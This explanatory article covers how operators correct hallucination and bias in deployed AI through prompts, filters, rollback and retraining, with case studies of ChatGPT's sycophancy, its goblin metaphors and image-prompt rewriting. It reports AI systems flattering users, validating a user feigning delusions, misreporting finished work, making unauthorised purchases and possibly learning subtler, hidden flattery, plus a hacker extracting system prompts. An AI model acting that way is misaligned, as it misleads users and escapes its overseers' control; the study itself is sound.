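# Correcting deployed AI systems: how hallucinations and bias are fixed after release

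## Where a deployed AI system can be changed

A deployed AI system is one that the public or a business already uses, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, an image generator, or the written summary above a page of search results. Such systems sometimes state things that are false, and some consistently favour a group or an opinion. Developers try to prevent both faults in training, the long process that sets a model's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour). Some faults survive training and are discovered in use. Whoever runs the system then has to address them, often within hours and without a new model available.

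Many of the changes an operator can make don't alter the model's weights. A chatbot consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, and each part can be changed. A patch corrects a system already in use without a new round of general training. A training-time fix changes the data, rewards or procedure developers use to train a model.

### The path of one question

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods and gives customers 30 days to return them. Its chat assistant runs on a language model that the shop rents from an AI company. A customer asks, "How long do I have to send back a kettle?" and the assistant answers, "60 days".

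The shop's software put a system prompt in front of the customer's question, with standing instructions such as to be polite and stick to the shop's products. In a step called retrieval, it then searched the shop's knowledge base, a collection of policy pages and product sheets, for passages resembling the question and added the best matches. The model received all of this as one long text and generated an answer. An output filter, which is a separate program, checked the answer for anything the shop does not want to display and passed the rest to the customer's screen.

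The wrong number could have entered the system at more than one point. Perhaps the shop used to allow 60 days, the old policy page is still in the knowledge base, and the model copied the number after retrieval found the page. Deleting the page fixes the error for every phrasing of the question that used to lead there. But if a leaflet about Christmas presents also gives the old number, some customers will still get it. The same upkeep problem comes up again with New York City's business chatbot.

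A quicker repair is to add a line to the system prompt saying that the returns period is 30 days. This takes effect with the next customer. But if retrieval still supplies the old page, the model receives two conflicting numbers and may use either one in its answer. The new line can also spoil answers that used to be right. For example, if the shop accepts returned knives for only 14 days, the model may now tell customers they have 30.

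Or perhaps retrieval found nothing about returns, and the model fell back on patterns from its training data, in which 60 days is an ordinary returns period. Changing the weights could make the model output 30, but the shop usually can't do this to a rented model, and weights are a poor place to store a number that may change next season. Changing a released model's weights makes more sense for facts that hold for all its users.

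The output filter works whatever caused the error. It could compare any number of days in an answer about returns with the true figure and replace the answer if they differ. It would catch "60 days" but miss "two months", and it might well block a correct sentence about a 60-day guarantee on toasters. In the interface, the shop can show a link to the policy page under every answer, pass questions about returns to an employee, or switch the assistant off.

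Operators can also roll back a faulty prompt or model, which means replacing it with an earlier version. If the wrong answers began on Tuesday and somebody changed the system prompt on Monday, restoring the old prompt is worth trying before anyone has found the cause. Doing so also undoes any improvements in Monday's version.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist.

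### Coverage, side effects and durability

Whichever part the shop changes, a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that the fix works. The fix should also have coverage, meaning that it works for rephrased questions and related cases, such as "I bought a kettle six weeks ago, is it too late?" A side effect is a worsening of behaviour that the fix was not meant to change, such as the answer about knives. Durability is whether the fix still works after further fixes, new data or a new version of the model.

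A shop can test all this with two lists of questions, one where the answers should change and one where they should stay the same, and rerun both after every later change to the system. Each question needs several runs because AI systems can respond differently to the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They add that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, so the shop should read some live conversations too.

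Fixes that catch more errors also tend to have more side effects. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of a period other than 30 days will catch more wrong answers than a narrower filter, but it will also block more correct ones.

### Why training leaves hallucinations and bias

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Under the wider definition, the shop's AI assistant has still hallucinated if it found no policy page and guessed "30 days" correctly. This matters to the shop because the same answer will be wrong when the policy changes. The wider definition also covers a false number copied from an outdated page, which some people would call only a data error.

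Bias is a systematic tilt in a system's outputs, such as towards a group, a political view or agreement with the user. A single answer can't establish it. If a customer service assistant offers a few days' grace to customers who write polished English and recites the policy to everyone else, each reply may be defensible on its own, and the tilt shows only when someone compares hundreds of them. Bias is therefore harder to spot than a wrong number, and harder to patch because there is no single sentence to correct.

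*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why false statements survive each of the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this quiz: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The model's error rate when it writes then obeys

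error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, taken together, at that threshold. The factor of two comes from the half-and-half make-up of the quiz. The last two terms are usually small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, which takes care of |V|/|E|. As for δ, a model with a large one could reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so ordinary pretraining tends to remove it.

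A model will make errors when it writes about things for which it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It can learn to recognize correct spellings because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. A small shop's returns period is nearly as arbitrary, but shops tend to choose from a few round numbers, which makes a wrong guess more believable.

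Hallucination is avoidable on this account. A program that looked up answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text badly. Later training could in principle push a model in that direction, but according to the same argument, benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, have limited how far it does so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, while the tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

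OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know". They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring because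 a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

The first half of the paper's case is a theorem whose assumptions favor the model, and the second half is an argument about incentives. The paper has no experiment showing that hallucinations fall when a developer changes the scoring, and OpenAI's two models surely differ in more than how they were graded. Better leaderboards would also leave at least one other cause in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model (a program that learns from their ratings and then scores answers in their place) picks up that preference.

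Some tests now penalise wrong answers. One of them, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has no penalty for declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and mostly declined to answer the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third on that measure at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a small model can recognise its limits more easily than a large one with partial knowledge of the answer.

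Bias enters at the same two stages. A model that imitates text well will also imitate its slant, much as it picks up common misconceptions. Human ratings then add the raters' shared preferences. Raters who like confident answers may also like answers that agree with them, and the reward model cannot distinguish good preferences from bad ones. Answering "I don't know" does not solve this either, because a slant can be in the tone or the choice of examples.

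### Training-time fixes compared with patches

Developers can act on these causes by selecting data, which means removing or adding text before training starts. They can also fine-tune a model by training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

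None of these training methods is a sensible way to tell a model about one shop's returns policy, but training could change the habit behind the error. A developer might reward the model for saying so when it finds no policy, which would benefit every shop that rents the model. The entries below describe tendencies and have many exceptions.

| | Training-time fix | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for a new model, less for a short round of fine-tuning | Minutes for a prompt, longer for a new filter |
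| Cost | High: computing, data, fresh testing | Low at first, then upkeep |
| Coverage | Can change a general habit | Often reaches only the page, topic or wording it names |
| Side effects | Can turn up anywhere in the model's behaviour | Easier to trace and undo |
| Durability | Lasts as long as the model does | Can lapse when prompt, documents or model change |
| Who can apply it | Whoever controls the weights | Often also the business that rents the model |

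Retraining can have side effects, although people tend to think of it as the thorough solution. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it. They also reprint a chart showing that, after pretraining, the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies arguing that reinforcement learning from human ratings may hide bad behaviour without eliminating it. If those studies are right, retraining is less durable than the table indicates.

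Patches depend on behaviour that only training can produce. Retrieval reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing, the model may still guess, like an exam candidate who loses no marks for a wrong answer. A complete knowledge base and a model trained to admit what it doesn't know protect the shop better together than either does alone.

### Where the border blurs

Some patches are made by training. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a patch of 50 "virtual tokens", which are sets of numbers placed before the user's text, where a system prompt would go. The numbers are learned in training and don't form readable words. The researchers start from a written instruction and then train the patch on answers from a safer model. A written safety prompt alone reduced toxic output only marginally, while the patch reduced it substantially and left the text about as fluent as the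 safer model's. The researchers also tried the method against bias. Producing such a patch takes computing power and examples, but an operator can add it to a running model and remove it later. It counts as a patch because it serves one purpose and requires no new general training.

What operators learn from live use can also feed back into the design of systems and the tests before release, as Rao and colleagues describe. Complaints from a thousand shops about invented returns periods may become training examples for the next model. When that model arrives, the extra line in the shop's system prompt may be unnecessary or may interact badly with the new behaviour, so the shop has to run its two lists of questions again.

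### Deployment corrections and what followed

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to list what a developer can do after releasing a model. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people design pathogens, but much of the list also suits less severe problems. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features (for example, by filtering its output), ban certain applications, or shut the model down. The paper cites two precedents for shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because of hallucinations. Neither had been out long enough for other products to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down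 models that other products depend on.

Nearly all of the list's twenty entries take something away from users. The main exception is removing a dangerous capability through fine-tuning or similar methods, which is further training after release. The list does not include rewriting a system prompt or correcting reference documents. The whole scheme also depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the restrictions are largely unenforceable.

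Later documents kept the general idea and added detail. The institute's follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), summarizes the list and repeats two demands of the 2023 report, that developers have thresholds for acting and that they monitor continuously so they notice when one is crossed. Rollback, which the 2023 list mentions only in passing, has become a standard item. The chip maker Nvidia names it in the safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists retraining and a return to a "known-safe" saved copy of a model among the steps a provider may have to take. Practice seems to lag behind. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025, one participant complained that the plan for what to do after monitoring found an anomaly was unclear.

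Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations reportedly did after AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, each represented by one news article, used a language model to extract the responses, and classified those from 6,893 entries. An existing scheme, which MIT researchers had compiled from published risk frameworks, did not fit the responses well enough, so they added one category for restrictions and withdrawals after an incident and another for denial. Their data cover what the press reported, and they make no claim about whether the responses worked. Records of engineering fixes and retraining mostly stay inside companies, so a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer is far more likely to leave a public record than a change to its prompt.

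## ChatGPT's flattery and goblin metaphors: new instructions, rollback and retraining

Companies rarely publish how they repaired a model, but OpenAI has done so for two faults that began in training and reached users. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter people, and from November 2025 successive models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI wrote an instruction against each fault, rolled back the flattering update, and later changed its training to address both.

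Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a bias towards agreeing with the user. It can do real damage when the user is wrong, angry or ill. The goblin metaphors are a harmless habit, but their cause is well documented because OpenAI measured how the habit spread. It published nothing comparable about the flattery.

### How user ratings led to flattery

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, describes how the company updated it. OpenAI had made five major updates in a year, each with new post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In post-training, the model first learns from a broad set of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.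 OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one gushing answer. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the gushing one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count a quarter as much as the primary signal, the candid answer totals 0.9 and the gushing one 0.725. If the two signals count equally, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4. The gushing answer scores higher whenever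 ratings count more than 0.6 times as much as the primary signal. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody decided to reward it and the primary signal still gives the candid answer a higher score.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI training, guesses that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks users make to rate answers. A textbook reward model learns from pairs of answers, of which a person preferred one, whereas a click rates a single answer without a comparison. Lambert suspects that this reward was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training found answers that scored well without being good. He says that reinforcement learning given several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. He also passes on a remark by the researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when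 the same person writes the question and rates the answer, which is how ratings in a chat window normally work.

The role of user ratings in the flattery is less certain than most retellings suggest. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, that the teams found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't include an experiment that removed the ratings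 signal and kept the rest of the update, which would have settled the matter.

### Why the tests did not catch it

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally showed good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. Its release process had no test for flattery, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

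OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everybody else's. Users preferred the answers from the candidate version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The test probably couldn't have caught the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had just trained the model on the same thing. A model that flatters its users will tend to score better on such a test than one that doesn't.

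The remaining check did pick up a problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought that HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company knew what the problem was and underrated it. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to a few people's impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

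### The Sunday-night instruction

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. In one example from VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clear thinking and self-trust. Late on Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version back overnight and paying users were to get it later on Tuesday, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

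OpenAI did not publish the two prompts. A hacker known as Pliny got the model to reveal them, and the developer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference during the conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It also called for authentic conversation and genuine curiosity. OpenAI replaced these lines with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly with the user", to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

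Announcing the change, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the flattery, according to an update from Willison, and other observers said that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Lambert points out that OpenAI had released new weights as well as a new prompt. The old line may still have made the flattery worse once the weights leaned towards agreement. Finding out would take four runs, pairing each prompt with each set of weights, and OpenAI has not reported this comparison.

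OpenAI changed the prompt first because that was quick. The rollback meant replacing the model on every machine that ran it, for a service that then had 500 million users a week. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The prompt was also the weaker fix, because a few sentences of instruction had to counteract an update that had made agreeable answers more likely in every kind of conversation. The prompt told the model to avoid "ungrounded" flattery, but the update had damaged the model's ability to judge which praise was deserved. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to steer something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully, so the company was relying more on changes in training.

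Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes two outside experts who doubted quick fixes in general. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford expected targeted measures to bring small improvements and thought a full solution would need substantial changes in how developers build and train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that a model told not to flatter may instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". OpenAI said its instruction was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figure for the actual reduction.

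### What the rollback restored

On Monday, OpenAI was already restoring the old version while its teams were still meeting to work out what had gone wrong. A rollback removes everything the update introduced, including faults no one has noticed yet, regardless of how a user phrases a question. OpenAI therefore lost the update's improvements too, and some users were sorry to see it go. Jang said that a number of them had found the outgoing, emoji-rich version creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming.

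The larger problem was that OpenAI went back to a version that was also sycophantic. Staff called it GG, and it dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but kept a milder form of it. OpenAI also adjusted GG's system prompt.

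The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not sort the cases by model version, and some of the conversations began before the April update, so the cases don't measure how much flattery remained after the rollback. They do suggest that being less flattering than the April version was too low a standard. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks OpenAI responded very well. That seems fair for the April update alone, but the bias toward flattery predated the update and remained in the default model until August.

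Rollback works best when a fault appears all at once and the previous version was good. If every recent version has some of the fault, the operator must choose how much progress to give up. OpenAI chose to give up about a month of progress.

### Retraining against flattery

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the April episode and states that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training. A reward signal had helped produce the flattery in April. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal to discourage it.

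On a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the ordinary GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. Lower scores are better. OpenAI also made a preliminary measurement on random samples of live answers and found that flattery was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

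The comparison used the latest GPT-4o, which came after the rollback and the new prompt. If the live figures are about right, training could have removed more than two thirds of the flattery that OpenAI could still detect after both patches. This is the best published measure of how far the patches fell short.

OpenAI's reported sycophancy scores warrant caution because the company trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, repeats Adler's objection, this time about training: punishing the flattery that a grader can see may teach the model a kind that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous. The commentary accepts that flattery was so crude at the time that making it subtler was a large short-term improvement. OpenAI's figures can't show whether the model learned subtler flattery, because it wouldn't appear in them either.

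Tests that measure something other than praise are more informative here. The newsletter The Signal cites research in which leading models such as GPT-5 produced convincing but flawed proofs of false mathematical statements about 29% of the time. Such a proof is a hallucination, but the model is also going along with the user's assumption that the statement is true, which it can do without complimenting the user. The newsletter also cites a finding that AI models endorse users' actions about 50% more often than people do, even when the user describes manipulating or deceiving someone. These results show that other measures still detect plenty of agreement after a fall of about 70% in one measure of flattery, though they don't show whether GPT-5 is better or worse than GPT-4o.

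OpenAI kept correcting the default model after its release. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a 3 October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65 to 80%. A chatbot can fail someone in distress without flattering them, but this problem is related to flattery and overlaps with the cases that had caused most alarm.

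After the retraining, some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend, a side effect that no test of correctness would show. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had released HH under much the same pressure. Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". OpenAI had promised a choice of default personalities at the time of the rollback, in its first statement about the flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, because a single one could not suit everybody. It later offered a personality called "Nerdy", and training for that personality produced the goblin metaphors.

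### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The company searched the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was very worried.

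The increase was much easier to notice with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting the creature metaphors. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. The parts OpenAI has published don't mention creatures, so the prompt can explain a playful tone but hardly the choice of goblins. Investigators turned to the rewards, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy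 style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That percentage measures how widespread the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

A third of the goblins still came from responses without the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI therefore tracked the words over the course of training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it. Mentions rose in nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop with five steps:

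1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The tic becomes more frequent in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step matters most for any repair because once goblins are in the training examples, the habit no longer depends on the Nerdy prompt or the reward that started it. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

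This evidence is stronger than OpenAI's evidence about flattery because it connects counts from live use with reward scores and the contents of the training data. It is still mostly observational. OpenAI does not describe training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether goblin metaphors still appeared, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from one setting to the other. However, the parallel rise is hard to explain another way.

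### An instruction for GPT-5.5 and new training for later models

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 was released without that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. A rollback would have helped little, since the earlier models had the same habit, and it would have meant giving up a better model to fix a minor flaw in style. The expense of retraining GPT-5.5 from scratch would have been even harder to justify.

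Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added a line to the Codex system prompt. The line, which Willison (2026) reproduces, bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It was public from the start because OpenAI had posted the document containing it with Codex's open-source code, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* describes. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that the model's fondness for goblins was one of the reasons for the line, according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*.

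A prompt suits this fault better than it suited flattery, because recognising a troll in a sentence takes less judgement than deciding whether a compliment is deserved. The named creatures match the tics that the investigation had found, and the wider clause about other animals makes it harder for the model to substitute new ones. A coding agent also has little need to mention animals, so the side effects should be small, and the exception for relevant questions covers work such as building a database for a zoo. However, OpenAI has not published counts with and without the line, so the only evidence of how well it works is the general impression that it helped.

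For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Either change alone would have been incomplete, because the training data already contained goblins and the reward would have kept producing more. Filtering can also remove legitimate text. A filter that deleted every mention of frogs, for example, would also delete material from biology and fairy tales.

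OpenAI then told users how to remove the instruction. Its post includes a short command that copies GPT-5.5's standing instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with what remains. The command was a joke, but it shows that the instruction only suppressed the habit, which was still in the weights. Anyone who could edit the prompt could bring the goblin metaphors back. A business that pays to use the model and writes its own system prompt would also lack the correction, since a line in Codex's prompt does not affect other products. This matters little for goblins, but when a prompt guards against flattery or something worse, the people who control the prompt also control whether the correction applies.

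### How much an instruction adds to training

OpenAI has since published a direct comparison of the two kinds of fix for a different fault, agents that act without permission. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company placed several models in realistic workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. It tested each model with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier model, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy. The table gives the share of runs with an unwanted outcome.

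| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unwanted outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The instruction more than halved the older model's failures. The newer model did better without the instruction than the older one did with it, and adding it to the newer model made only a small difference. This fits what OpenAI had said about prompts in the GPT-5 report. But the instruction was nearly as effective as switching to the newer model at preventing unauthorised purchases, which it covers explicitly. It was much less effective against unauthorised messages to outsiders, although it covers some of those too. It reduced the older model's rate from 12.9% to 8.4%, while the newer model's rate was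 1.7% without it. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what the training achieved.

OpenAI still uses instructions even as its training has improved. It says all its own products carry a standard developer prompt meant to prevent deceptive behaviour, such as claiming that work is done when it is not. It tests its models without that prompt to see how they behave on their own.

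### Whether the faults came back

The goblin metaphors returned once, in GPT-5.5, after OpenAI had withdrawn the personality that started them. The published counts stop with that model. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI changed the reward and the data, so the counts can't show whether those changes worked.

The GPT-5 scores remain OpenAI's clearest before-and-after measurement of flattery. OpenAI also promised in its post-mortem to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests look good. Willison had found the first statement thin, but he welcomed this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* and compared the post-mortem to a good one for a technical outage.

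OpenAI faced a test of that promise in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become less lazy but had got worse in two other respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is flattery, but like HH, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the model was better in some ways and worse in its behaviour.

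## Instructions meant to correct bias: Gemini's images and Grok's replies

OpenAI's instruction against flattery was too weak. An instruction against bias can also go too far, or "correct" something that only its author considers a bias. Google and xAI both had this problem with public products, and the US government may have had it with its own chatbot. Developers have used such instructions since at least 2022 in image generators, where it is easiest to see how the method works.

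### Rewriting the request for a picture

An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. If most of the doctors in its training pictures are men, it will mostly draw men when somebody asks for "a doctor". The operator can counter this without changing the model by editing the prompt before the model receives it. A program checks whether the prompt mentions a person without giving a sex or ethnicity, and adds a word or two if it does. The model then receives "a doctor, woman" or "a doctor, Black man", while the user sees only the picture. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* also explains the practice with the example of a doctor.

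Suppose the model draws a woman for a share b of plain requests for a doctor. The program rewrites a share r of those requests and picks "woman" with probability q. If the model always follows the added word, then

share of women = r × q + (1 − r) × b

If women appear in 10% of the model's pictures without rewriting (b), the operator chooses a share of 50% (q), and the program rewrites 80% of requests (r), women appear in 42% of the pictures overall. If the program rewrites every request, the share equals q, regardless of b. The bias remains in the model's weights, though, so switching the program off returns the share to 10%.

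OpenAI introduced a change of this kind to its image generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique "applied at the system level" to prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't publish the percentages behind that ratio. The percentage before the change can't have been above about 8%, or twelve times it would exceed 100%, but the percentage afterward could have been anywhere from very low to nearly 100%. The ratio also doesn't measure whether other pictures got worse.

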